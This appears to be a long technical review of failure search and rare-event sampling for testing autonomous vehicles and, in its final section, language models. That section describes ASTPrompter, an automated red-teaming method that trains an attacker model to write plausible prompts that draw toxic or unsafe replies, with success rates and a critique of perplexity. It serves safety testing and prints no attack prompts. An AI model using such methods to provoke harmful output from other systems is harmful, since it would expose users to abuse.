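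Xu and colleagues tried this on a self-parking car, a humanoid robot that has to stay upright, and a small self-driving car called DonkeyCar. With its best search method, DreamTest found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures, respectively, in 50 tests. The best competing models, which predict failure from the configuration alone, found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid could be due to chance.

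The study counts only failures that do not already appear in the training log. On DonkeyCar, a genetic algorithm that started from logged failures produced 36.8 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact copies of old ones. The 3.8 new ones covered an average of 1.1 kinds of behaviour, grouped by how the car left the road. When DreamTest ranked 3,000 fresh roads and tested the top 50, it found 12.2 new failures of 4.8 kinds. Xu and colleagues suggest that the world model was too accurate for the genetic algorithm, because it scored the area around a known crash so highly that the search never left it. The same algorithm found more new failures with some less accurate models.

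DreamTest has no likelihood penalty. Its configurations come from a generator or from small changes to logged ones, so plausibility depends on what the generator can produce. Failures are also binary, with no measure of severity.

A learned model can also cause the search to miss failures. One measure of its accuracy is the chance that it scores a random failing configuration above a random safe one; guessing would give 50%. For parking, DreamTest reached about 82% on configurations like those in the log and 63% when the target parking space was not in the log. A failure unlike anything in the controller's training may therefore get a low score, in which case the simulator will never run it.

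### Ranked too low or never reached

A severe failure can be absent from the results for two reasons. In an *objective miss*, it has a lower reward than milder failures, so even a perfect search would leave it out. In a *search miss*, it would have had the highest reward, but the search never reached it.

More computing time can fix a search miss, but it can make an objective miss worse. A weak search sometimes finds a severe failure by chance and returns it because it has found nothing that scores higher. A stronger search goes on to find a more likely but minor collision and returns that instead.

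A tester who knows of a severe failure that the search didn't return can find out whether the search or its reward is at fault by scoring that failure with the same reward. The search missed it if it scores higher than everything the search returned, and the reward is at fault if it scores lower. The known failure might come from an accident report or from a second search with a different reward.

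By this test, deep reinforcement learning's failure to find a collision at the medium crossing was a search miss. Any collision there would have scored far above the −100,000 of a safe run, and tree search found collisions there. The missing collisions at five of the 32 starting points are also search misses. The case of the child who runs out eight metres ahead is an objective miss under the RSS reward, and a longer search would not change that.

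The 25 identical failures with two cars are harder to classify. The tree search returned only its 25 best runs, so it may have found a car that braked too little and ranked that run lower, or it may never have found one. Corso and colleagues could have determined which by scoring the four such failures from their second search with the original reward. The improvement in the second search doesn't show which explanation is right, because a bonus for new paths both raises the rank of unusual failures and directs the search to unexplored places.

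None of the rewards at the crossing includes the car's speed at impact, so a search that found both a collision at 25 miles per hour and a brush against a nearly stationary car could report the less severe brush first.

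## Simulated traffic: adjusting realism after training

A hand-written disturbance model works poorly for traffic because what is normal for a driver depends on the road and on everyone nearby. For example, hard braking is common at the back of a queue but very unusual on an empty motorway. Testers therefore often use a *learned traffic model*, a neural network trained on recorded driving that predicts how each vehicle will move next and how likely each movement is. Others write explicit rules for realistic motion, such as limits on acceleration.

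### Likelihood under a learned traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, an early method of the first kind. Its traffic model represents each vehicle's motion over the next six seconds as a short list of numbers and learns which lists are likely in a given scene. STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the lists until some vehicle hits the tested car, penalizing unlikely lists.

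The recordings contained no collisions, so a strong penalty on unlikely motion made collisions hard to produce. Rempe and colleagues therefore multiply each vehicle's penalty by a factor that falls towards zero as that vehicle becomes the most likely to hit the tested car. The penalty is weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash, although a model of vehicle steering still keeps its motion physically possible.

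The learned model still helped with realism. STRIVE's colliding vehicles accelerated about half as hard as those from a search that controlled one vehicle's acceleration directly, and they left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%).

Later methods tried other ways to keep the motion believable. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) traces this work from STRIVE to KING, which added constraints on vehicle motion, and CAT, which generates collisions while the tested car is still learning to drive. It describes a recurring tension: searching only for collisions produces unrealistic behaviour, but strict realism constraints may make collisions harder to cause.

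### Rules for realistic motion

Most of these methods fix the balance between collisions and realism in advance. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, made it adjustable with a system called SAGE. They took 370 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and gave one vehicle in each scene, the opponent, a new path. A network already trained to predict traffic proposes 32 candidate paths, and each candidate scores

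w × R − (1 − w) × P

where R rewards danger, P penalises unrealistic motion, and w is the *adversarial weight*, between 0 and 1. The danger reward R is

- 10 × (1 − t/T) if the opponent hits the tested car, where t is the time of first contact and T is the length of the run
- e^(−0.2d) if it does not, where d is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two vehicles

Nie and colleagues treat this reward as a measure of severity because they consider early collisions harder to avoid. But the reward doesn't depend on impact speed, and a collision that leaves the tested car no time to react reveals little about its software. A near miss with the centres 2.5 metres apart also receives 0.61, more than any collision in the last 6% of the run.

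The realism penalty P is the sum of a kinematic and a behavioural part:

| Part | Motion it penalises | Soft limit | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Speeding up or braking | 7 m/s² | 5 |
| Kinematic | Sideways acceleration | 6 m/s² | 5 |
| Kinematic | Rate of turning | 0.8 radians per second | 5 |
| Behavioural | Total change of heading over the run | 180° | 5 |
| Behavioural | Turning while almost stationary | None | 3 |

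For each quantity with a limit, the penalty is the factor times ln(1 + e^(size − limit)), with angles in radians. It is small well below the limit and grows steadily above it. The last row penalizes vehicles for spinning on the spot, a behavior CAT sometimes produced.

Because the limits are soft, even an opponent that drives straight at constant speed has a kinematic penalty of 1.87 and a behavioural penalty of 0.21. Published scores are meaningful only relative to these minimums. A kinematic score of 2.0 is close to perfect, and a score of 2.5 is about five times as far above the minimum.

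Separate map rules forbid the opponent from crossing a road edge or hitting a background vehicle. During training, any path that obeys these rules counts as better than any path that breaks them, however dangerous or smooth the rule-breaking path is. This strongly favors compliance but doesn't guarantee it, and only about 90% of the paths complied.

### Two experts and a dial

SAGE learns from pairs of candidate paths. For each pair, training makes the better path more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the original network. Nie and colleagues trained two *experts* this way from the same starting network. The one trained with w at 0.9 favours collisions, and the one trained with w at 0.1 favours realistic motion.

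To get a balance in between, the tester averages the two networks, parameter by parameter:

mixed network = (1 − w) × realism expert + w × adversarial expert

If a parameter is 0.2 in the realism expert and 0.6 in the adversarial one, it is 0.4 in an even mixture. The mixed network proposes a new set of paths, and SAGE picks the one that scores highest at the tester's chosen balance. The tester can change the balance without further training.

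Averaging two neural networks usually fails, but it can work here because both experts started from the same network and changed only slightly from it. Nie and colleagues prove that, for an idealised reward shaped like a smooth hill, mixing reproduces the best network for any balance between 0.1 and 0.9. Even then, mixing misses the same trade-offs as the weighted sums described earlier, so their claim that a tester can reach every worthwhile trade-off is too strong.

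The dial also needs calibrating. An even mixture caused collisions in 50.4% of scenes, close to the 50.7% for a network trained separately with w at 0.3, whereas one trained at 0.5 reached 58.0%. A tester should therefore set the dial by the results it produces, not by its nominal value.

### What happens as the balance moves

Nie and colleagues tested SAGE on four drivers in the MetaDrive simulator. The replay driver repeats the recorded path and never reacts. The others are a driver trained by reinforcement learning, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, and a cautious rule-based driver that knows the exact positions of nearby vehicles and slows down when it predicts a collision. The penalties below come from the replay tests, and those for the other drivers are nearly the same.

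| Adversarial weight | Replay | Learned | Intelligent Driver Model | Cautious | Behavioural penalty | Kinematic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 21.0% | 11.1% | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 33.5% | 19.8% | 1.43 | 2.48 |

With the replay driver, the first half of the dial's range adds 34 percentage points of collisions and raises the behavioural penalty by only 0.15. The second half adds 26 points and raises the penalty by 0.95, about eight times as much per point. Realism therefore declines faster in the second half but does not drop suddenly, and the collision rate also rises smoothly at the settings in between.

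The best setting depends on the driver. For the learned driver, the first half of the dial adds only 2.5 points and the second half adds almost 15. A tester who chose 0.5 because it worked well on recorded paths would miss most of the extra collisions that SAGE can cause with the learned driver.

Some of the learned driver's collisions may be unrelated to the opponent. In a separate experiment, a driver trained the same way on unaltered traffic collided in 23% of ordinary recorded scenes.

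Setting w above 1 or below 0 in the mixing formula made the rewards drop sharply. At 1.5, for instance, the formula subtracts half of the realism expert, which removes some of what that expert learned. Nie and colleagues produced more extreme behaviour without this drop by adding a multiple of the change that training had made to the original network.

### Comparison with other generators

With the replay driver, SAGE at full strength caused fewer collisions than two of the competing methods but had the lowest total realism penalty. CAT picks the candidate path most likely to cause a collision, AdvTrajOpt and KING adjust a path in small steps, and the rule-based generator bends the opponent's path into the tested car's. The last column compares the opponents' accelerations with those in the recordings, and zero would be a perfect match.

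| Generator | Collisions | Behavioural penalty | Kinematic penalty | Difference from recorded accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 2.80 | 5.61 | 2.08 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 3.14 | 1.56 |
| SAGE, full strength | 76.2% | 1.43 | 2.48 | 2.10 |
| AdvTrajOpt | 70.5% | 4.50 | 2.78 | 1.75 |
| KING | 40.9% | 5.88 | 3.43 | 0.97 |

SAGE's penalties are low partly because it trained on the same penalties and the same 370 scenes that the comparison uses. KING and AdvTrajOpt also used SAGE's reward, but CAT did not. The explicit penalty may not be the main reason for SAGE's lead over CAT, however. Without it, SAGE's behavioural penalty rose only to 1.97, still far below CAT's 8.94.

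SAGE does worse than CAT, AdvTrajOpt and KING on the measure in the last column, which it was not trained on. Its speeds differ more from the recorded speeds at a weight of 0 (9.3) than at a weight of 1 (8.1), even though 0 is meant to be the most realistic setting. Nie and colleagues suggest that SAGE finds coherent manoeuvres that are rare in the recordings. If so, a manoeuvre with a low realism penalty is smooth but not necessarily common.

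Realism did seem to matter when the generators were used to train a car. The car trained against the rule-based generator had the lowest collision rate in ordinary traffic, 13% compared with 16% for the car trained with SAGE. But it drove much more slowly and completed only 63% of its route on average, compared with 77%, so training against implausible attacks can apparently make a car drive too cautiously.

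### A sharper trade-off

A newer method, *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses the learned model more strictly. It divides a vehicle's possible movements at each step into 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. A traffic model ranks these by likelihood, and the opponent may choose only from the top *n*. Among those, SaFeR picks the one that brings the opponent closest to the tested car, unless a second network predicts that the car could no longer avoid a crash.

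| Movements allowed | Collisions with a replayed car | Scenes a reactive planner solved | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Going from 10 movements to 20 nearly quadruples the collision rate and hardly changes the speeds. Going from 20 to 50 adds 3 percentage points to the collision rate but triples the difference from recorded speeds. Cui and colleagues chose 20, which is clearly the best of the four settings, but they tested nothing between 10 and 20 or between 20 and 50. A tester with a different traffic model could easily choose a setting that produces far fewer collisions or much less realistic speeds.

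The rank of a movement is also a crude measure of its likelihood. The twentieth choice may be extremely improbable when the traffic model assigns nearly all the probability to a few movements, but ordinary at a junction where many movements are plausible. The improbabilities also don't add up over a run, as they do under a likelihood penalty. A run of sixteen steps that always takes a 1% option is 10^16 times less likely than one that always takes a 10% option, but SaFeR accepts both if every option is in the top twenty.

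*Video2Track* (2026) generates manoeuvres for real test tracks and aims for a chosen time gap between two vehicles. With the realism weight fixed, raising the adversarial weight at first brought the gap closer to the target. Raising it further did not consistently improve the results, and the manoeuvres could require harsher acceleration.

### Smooth, common and like a real crash

SAGE's rules are based only on the opponent's own motion. An ordinary right-angle turn at a junction raises the opponent's behavioural penalty from 0.21 to at least 0.94. Braking from 90 kilometres an hour to a standstill on an empty motorway, at a steady 5 m/s², raises its kinematic penalty by only about 0.4. The rules therefore rate stopping on a motorway for no reason as more realistic than turning left at a junction. They are good at excluding cars that spin on the spot, but they don't measure how often real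 drivers perform a given manoeuvre.

A learned traffic model does use the surroundings, but it learns mostly from uneventful driving. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) argues that fitting a model to such data makes it less likely to produce dangerous behaviour. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) measured the effect in two models that predict road scenes, Vista and GEM. They predicted a collision in only 9% and 12% of accident scenes, even though a collision was imminent, and in 2% of ordinary clips. The paper's own model learned to predict collisions when they were imminent and rarely predicted them in routine driving, so the bias isn't inevitable.

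Learned models can also crash too often in simulation, which may make failures look more common than they are. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), learned models of highway driving crashed and left the road far more often than rule-based ones.

The effect of this bias depends on how the tester uses the likelihood. If a model underestimates the likelihood of every crash by the same factor, the ranking of crashes stays the same, but a minimum-likelihood cutoff may exclude them all. If it underestimates the likelihood of violent crashes more than that of gentle ones, the ranking will favour the gentle ones.

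The shape of the disturbance model matters for the same reason. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared a Gaussian model of driving behaviour with a shifted power law, which makes large deviations more likely. In simulation, the power law gave a crash rate of 3.1 × 10^-6, statistically indistinguishable from the real-world figure, while the Gaussian consistently gave too few crashes. Matching the overall rate is a check that neither SAGE's penalties nor SaFeR's ranking has passed, though it doesn't prove that each kind of crash has the right likelihood.

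Another check is to compare generated crashes with real crashes rather than ordinary driving, because behavior that is unusual on a normal commute, such as noticing a danger late and braking hard, may be typical of crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) makes this comparison for a generator called CrashSim, using the type of crash, the driver's reaction time and how hard the driver braked. It reports that CrashSim matches real crashes more closely than competing generators do.

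## Sampling many failures instead of finding the likeliest one

A tester who trusts the disturbance model can draw failures at random, each in proportion to how often it would occur in real use, and judge their severity afterwards, instead of searching for a single best failure. This approach needs no penalty weight, because a failure's likelihood determines how often it appears in the sample. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers these methods.

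The tester samples from the *failure distribution*:

p(x | failure) = f(x) p(x) / μ

Here f(x) is 1 if the trajectory x ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and μ is the total probability of failure. Safe trajectories get probability 0, and dividing by μ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

The most likely failure is the peak of this distribution, because dividing every probability by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Adaptive stress testing looks for that peak. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) of NASA point out in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that, with enough training, the method's best results all become minor variations of one trajectory.

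### Why the peak can mislead

Suppose a system can fail along one trajectory with a probability of 10^-5, and along 1,000 slight variations of a different failure with a probability of 10^-7 each. Adaptive stress testing returns the single trajectory, as in the earlier example of 501 failing trajectories. But the variations have a total probability of 10^-4, so about 91 out of 100 failures drawn from the failure distribution would be variations.

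With continuous disturbances, the variations cover a wide region of low probability density beside a narrow peak. The density of one trajectory is the height of the distribution at a single point, but the risk also depends on how widely failures spread around that point. Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers can easily mistake a tiny density for an exceptionally low risk.

### What plain sampling costs

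The simplest way to sample the failure distribution is to simulate at random and keep the failures. In *Rare Event Simulation*, Beck and Zuev (2015) call this inefficient for events with a probability of about one in a thousand or less.

The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on how many failures turn up. If a tester expects *k* failures, the actual count typically varies by about √k, which is a relative error of 1/√k. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires 100 failures, or 100 million runs if one run in a million fails.

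In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) needed genuine failures of a simulated lunar lander for comparison. Collecting 1,000 of them took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

A batch of n runs without a failure still sets an upper limit of about 3/n on μ, at 95% confidence. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 random truck simulations without a collision, which is compatible with any collision rate up to about 0.15%.

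### Importance sampling, step by step

Importance sampling, which the cross-entropy method described earlier builds on, reduces the number of runs:

1. Choose a proposal distribution q(x) that makes failures common.
2. Draw a trajectory from q and simulate it.
3. If the run fails, record the weight p(x)/q(x). If it does not, record zero.
4. Average the records over all runs, including the safe ones. This average estimates μ.

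If a trajectory is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the disturbance model, giving it a weight of 1/1,000 corrects for the oversampling.

Suppose a car fails whenever a Gaussian sensor error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million readings. The tester draws errors from a Gaussian with the same spread but centred on 4.75. Half the runs now fail, and an error of exactly 4.75 has a weight of about 0.000013. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% takes about 540 runs instead of 100 million.

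### A missed failure can look like a precise estimate

If the car also fails when the error is below −4.75, the true probability of failure doubles to two in a million. But the proposal almost never draws a negative error that large, so the tester's 540 runs still give an estimate of one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%.

The estimator is unbiased because the proposal gives every negative error some probability, but only about one draw in 10^21 would land in the missing region, and its weight would be enormous. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

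In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed the problem in tests on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to keep upright. Random torques can make it fall left or right. The researchers ran each method ten times, with 50,000 simulations per run.

| Method | Average error in μ | Spread between trials |
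|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −39% | 99% |
| Cross-entropy method | −54% | 5% |
| Their method | −4% | 6% |

The cross-entropy method only pushed the pendulum in one direction, so it missed about half of the risk. Its ten trials agreed closely, so a tester who didn't know the true value would probably have trusted them. Plain sampling was also far off on average, but its trials disagreed so much that nobody would have trusted them.

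The paper's own method lets the proposal depend on the current state. A neural network takes the pendulum's angle and speed and sets the mean and spread of the next torque. It learns to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it already leans, so one network covers falls in either direction. The method had the smallest average error on all four systems in the study, although its estimates still varied by 27% between trials on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The study estimated the true values from ten million random runs. For the pendulum, these contained only about 196 failures, which makes the reference value uncertain by about 7%, so the remaining 4% error means little.

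A sampler can miss failures even when it was designed to avoid this. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) presents a method that learns several proposals at once to capture different kinds of failure. Delecki and colleagues tested it and found that its estimates were on average 91% too low for both the collision-avoidance task and an F-16 autopilot. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three failure regions, where samplers overlook the third more easily as failures become rarer.

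Lipkis and Agogino suggest adding an upper limit from plain sampling. That limit may be loose, but no choice of proposal can distort it.

### The NASA study

Lipkis and Agogino used adaptive stress testing to build the proposal, so that information from the search about how to cause failures would guide the sampling. They tested this on a deliberately trivial system with a known answer.

An aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps. Its starting distance from the centre line has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each step adds a sideways gust with a standard deviation of 0.03. The aircraft does not correct its course, and it fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the centre line. The final position has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 10 × 0.03²) = 0.138, so a failure is a deviation of more than 7.25 standard deviations. Its probability is 4.02 × 10^-13, and plain sampling would need about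 250 trillion runs to estimate that probability with a 10% error.

The study first used reinforcement learning to train a policy, over 25,000 runs, to choose likely gusts that cause a failure. The testers then simulated ten million further runs. At each step they drew an ordinary gust and, with a probability of 95%, added the gust that the policy chose. Leaving the ordinary gust unchanged 5% of the time keeps the weight of any one step below 20, but the weights of ten steps can still multiply to 10^13.

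The estimate was 3.25 × 10^-13, which is 19% too low, with a reported standard deviation of 1.38 × 10^-13. If that standard deviation is accurate, plain sampling would need about 14 trillion runs to reach the same precision.

But the reported standard deviation is probably much too small. The published algorithm changes the gusts but draws the starting position from its ordinary distribution. Half of all failures begin more than about 0.53 from the centre line, which is over five standard deviations out. Ten million ordinary starts would include only about one that far away. Even with ideal gusts, the true standard deviation would be about 1.3 × 10^-12, nine times the reported value and three times the probability itself, so it was somewhat lucky that the study's estimate came within 19%.

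Lipkis and Agogino warn that varying the starting position greatly increases the variance, and they recommend more runs. Shifting the starting positions towards failure as well, and including them in the weights, would require far fewer runs.

The policy leads only to the most likely failure from each starting state, so it can miss other failures possible from that state. Lipkis and Agogino also found that partly trained policies consistently underestimate the risk, and that the estimates tend to get worse as runs get longer.

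### Learning to generate failures

A newer approach trains a generative model to produce failures directly. *Diffusion-based failure sampling*, by Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that gradually removes noise from a random input to produce a sequence of disturbances. The tester simulates a batch of these sequences, measures how close each run came to failure, retrains the model on the sequences that came closest, and repeats until the model's sequences cause failures.

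To check the results, they compared 1,000 generated runs with 1,000 genuine failures from plain sampling. *Coverage* is the share of genuine failures that have at least one generated failure nearby.

| System and method | Runs that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander, diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| F-16 autopilot, adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
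| F-16 autopilot, diffusion model | 69% | 98% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused failures more often but found only a small fraction of the ways the lander can fail. The diffusion model still missed 12% of them, and coverage does not show whether those were the severe ones or whether the model produces each kind of failure in the right proportion. The published training procedure does not weight the runs by p(x)/q(x), so the proportions need not match, and the study doesn't estimate μ.

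*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applies the same idea to a car at a four-way intersection. Its model can generate failures from any starting traffic situation the tester supplies, without a new search for each situation.

Warner and colleagues also used diffusion-based failure sampling for the diverse search they ran on their commercial truck in 2026. The collisions it found were much more likely than those from adaptive stress testing, with an average log-likelihood of −1,491 compared with −2,870. Differences in run length may explain part of the gap, and so may the reward used in adaptive stress testing. In preliminary tests, lowering the penalty for a safe run from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the average log-likelihood from −5,360 to −2,124 but reduced the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 72%. The trained search also pushed the perceived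 vehicle to the right for no benefit before causing the collision by pushing it to the left.

The diffusion model was less effective at finding failures in the commercial truck than in the research systems. It found nine collisions, which are far too few to describe a failure distribution. Each collision cost about 52 cents of computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing.

### Measuring the worst failures

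With a sample of failures, a tester can measure severity without adding it to the search reward. Average severity is a poor summary because a few very severe failures hardly change it. *Tail measures* describe only the worst part of the sample. The *value at risk* at 1% is the severity that only 1% of failures exceed. The *conditional value at risk* at 1% is the mean severity of the worst 1%.

Suppose two cars each have 1,000 collisions in simulation, 990 of them at 5 metres per second. The other ten are at 6 metres per second for the first car and 20 for the second. The average is 5.01 for the first car and 5.15 for the second, and the value at risk is 5 for both. The mean of the worst 1% shows the difference a tester would want to know about, since it is 6 for the first car and 20 for the second.

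Moss, Gupta and colleagues at Stanford used such measures in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (2021) to compare three simulated drivers. Two were simple formulas for following traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model and the Princeton model. The third was a planner that repeatedly optimises its path over a short horizon, which they deliberately left untuned. They ran adaptive stress testing on each driver in six common crash situations and recorded the closing speed at every collision.

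They then combined seven measures into one risk score, the area of a shape on a circular chart. Four of the measures describe severity, and the other three describe how readily the search found failures and how likely those failures were.

| Driver | Runs with a collision | Mean closing speed | Mean of the tail | Risk score, failure measures × 10 | Risk score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
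| Intelligent Driver Model | 88% | 1.05 | 1.39 | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton model | 72% | 0.93 | 1.17 | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Planner | 33% | 2.46 | 4.06 | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The planner crashes least often but hardest. It has the lowest risk score when the failure measures count ten times as much as the others, and the highest when all seven measures count equally. The severity measures no longer depend on the penalty weight, but the risk score depends on another arbitrary weight. This one is easier to examine, because anyone can recalculate the score without running new simulations.

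The collision rates in the table come from the search, and Moss and colleagues label them as biased. For the Intelligent Driver Model, plain sampling gave a collision in 0.16% of runs when merging onto a highway and in 18.9% at a pedestrian crossing. The search used in the risk study caused a collision in more than 99% of runs in both situations, so its rate does not show the hundredfold difference in risk. Lipkis and Agogino's slides report a 97% failure rate for a trained policy against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. Likewise, this is not a rate to expect in use.

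The severities have the same bias, because the search determines which collisions enter the sample. Importance weights would correct this. The tester would sort the collisions from worst to mildest, add up their weights until they reach 1% of the total, and take the weighted average severity of that group.

A tail measure also needs many failures. The planner collided in 1.5% of runs at the crossing intersection. If each search had 1,000 runs, as in the study's other experiments, that would be about 15 collisions, too few to pick out the worst 1%. The study's example code uses the worst 20% instead, which here would be three collisions.

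### When sampling removes the trade-off

If the disturbance model is trustworthy and there are enough runs, a tester no longer has to choose between plausible and severe failures during the search. The sample contains both kinds, with weights that give their true shares, and the tester can score the failures on any scale of harm afterwards.

A tester may still need many samples to find a rare failure. In the earlier example with three failures, the catastrophe had a probability of 10^-7 and made up about one failure in 1,000, so a tester would have to draw about 3,000 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A proposal that also favours severity reduces this number. If it drew failures in proportion to severity times probability, the catastrophe would make up about 81% of the draws, and the weights would restore its true share in the estimate. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023)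 also uses sampling to look for failures that are both likely and severe.

Slow simulators make it difficult to sample many failures. The truck simulations took about 47 seconds each, so the 50,000 runs that Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer used for one estimate would take about 27 days.

More runs cannot correct a wrong disturbance model. The runway example assumes that gusts are independent, and under that assumption even a perfect sampler would estimate the probability of failure at 4 × 10^-13. If every pair of gusts had a correlation of 0.1, the probability would be about 3,000 times as high. If a single gust lasted for the whole approach, the probability would be 1.6 in 1,000, about four billion times as high, although the gust at each step would be no stronger.

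This also weakens a safeguard in the truck study. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest errors the specification allows, and they argue that any sensor that meets it should therefore be at least as safe as the one they modeled. But the specification limits only the size of each error, not how long it lasts. A sensor with smaller errors that persist for several seconds could cause more collisions than their model predicts.

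## Language models: searching for likely prompts that lead to harmful answers

A good disturbance model is even harder to write when the surroundings are a person who can type anything. If the system under test is a language model, the disturbances are the user's messages, the trajectory is the conversation, and the failure event is a harmful answer, such as abuse or encouragement to self-harm. Nobody has a distribution of everything people type to chatbots, but a language model assigns a probability to any text, including a prompt, and testers can use that as a substitute.

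Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one the next time. How often harm occurs in use therefore depends on the probability that someone sends the prompt and the probability that the model then answers harmfully. Some methods estimate the first probability and others the second, and readers can easily confuse the two.

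### Perplexity

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole prompt. Every extra token makes the product smaller, so testers usually work with an average called *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

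where n is the number of tokens. Suppose the four tokens of a short prompt have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had to pick each token from ten equally likely ones. Predictable text has a low perplexity.

### ASTPrompter

In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its larger version, GPT-2 XL. They objected that the prompts found by earlier automated searches worked but were often nonsense nobody would type.

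Each run starts with a harmless comment from the discussion site Reddit. A second language model, the attacker, adds some text, and the tested model continues from there. This happens three times. The attacker's reward for each turn is

α × T(reply) + ζ × T(prompt and reply together) + γ × log p(prompt) / n

T is a score between 0 and 1 from a classifier that detects toxic text, and α, ζ and γ are weights. The last term is the likelihood penalty, which equals minus γ times the logarithm of the perplexity. The value of p comes from the tested model. To train the attacker, Hardy and colleagues had it write two alternatives at each turn, had the tested model continue both, and made the attacker more likely to write the alternative with the higher reward.

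The penalty had a large effect. In the original experiments, removing it raised the share of toxic replies from 33% to 75%.

A later version of the paper uses newer models and a different classifier, Llama Guard. The table shows that version's results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with the average log perplexity converted back to perplexity.

| Source of the prompts | Perplexity | Unsafe replies | Unsafe exchanges |
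|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on known toxic prompts | 34 | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| Untrained attacker | 21 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 83 | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 72 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies about five times as often as the next best method. Hardy and colleagues say that it barely changes perplexity compared with ordinary model text. That is fair for a single token, but the difference accumulates over a whole prompt. A perplexity of 39 rather than 21 lowers the natural log-probability by an average of about 0.6 per token, which makes a 20-token prompt about e^12, or 160,000, times less likely.

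The last column counts exchanges in which the attacker's text and the reply are unsafe when read together. In at least 18% of turns, the exchange counted as unsafe although the reply on its own did not. Hardy and colleagues included this term to catch text that becomes harmful only in combination, but it also rewards an attacker for writing offensive text itself. Their attackers often used profanity, sexual content or divisive political topics.

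The study also built an attacker from each of four models and tested every attacker against all four models. The average unsafe score of the replies was between 0.66 and 0.76 for the attacker built from Mistral, whichever model it attacked, and never above 0.07 for the one built from TinyLlama. The scores therefore depend much more on the attacker than on the tested model, and a tester could not use them to decide which of the four models is safest.

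ASTPrompter was designed for models that only continue text and have not yet been trained to answer users and refuse some requests, so none of this carries over directly to chatbots.

### Fluent prompts and common prompts

The row for human-written prompts counts against perplexity as a measure of plausibility, because these prompts have more than three times the perplexity of the untrained attacker's text. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this result. The writers were trying to provoke a chatbot, so they may not be typical users, but a likelihood penalty would still favour a machine's imitation of a person over their prompts.

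Averaging over tokens adds to the problem. Suppose a carefully worded question has 15 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and a misspelt one has 5 tokens and a perplexity of 400. The log-likelihood is −45 for the first and −30 for the second, so the misspelt question is about three million times as likely under the model. ASTPrompter's reward would still be higher for the careful one because its average token is more predictable. A long, mostly predictable prompt can also score well despite one bizarre phrase, just as a long run in a simulator can dilute a single large shock.

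Even without the average, a prompt's likelihood would differ from how often users send it, because a model trained on web pages and books learns how often text appears in those sources. People rarely publish the messages they send to a chatbot, which may contain half a sentence, a pasted error log or two languages at once. A polished opening line from a novel, however, may have a low perplexity although hardly anyone would send it as a prompt.

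If a million users describe the same worry in a million different sentences, each sentence is extremely rare but the situation is common. A search for the single most likely prompt would miss that situation, just as a search for the most likely trajectory can miss a broad region of failures.

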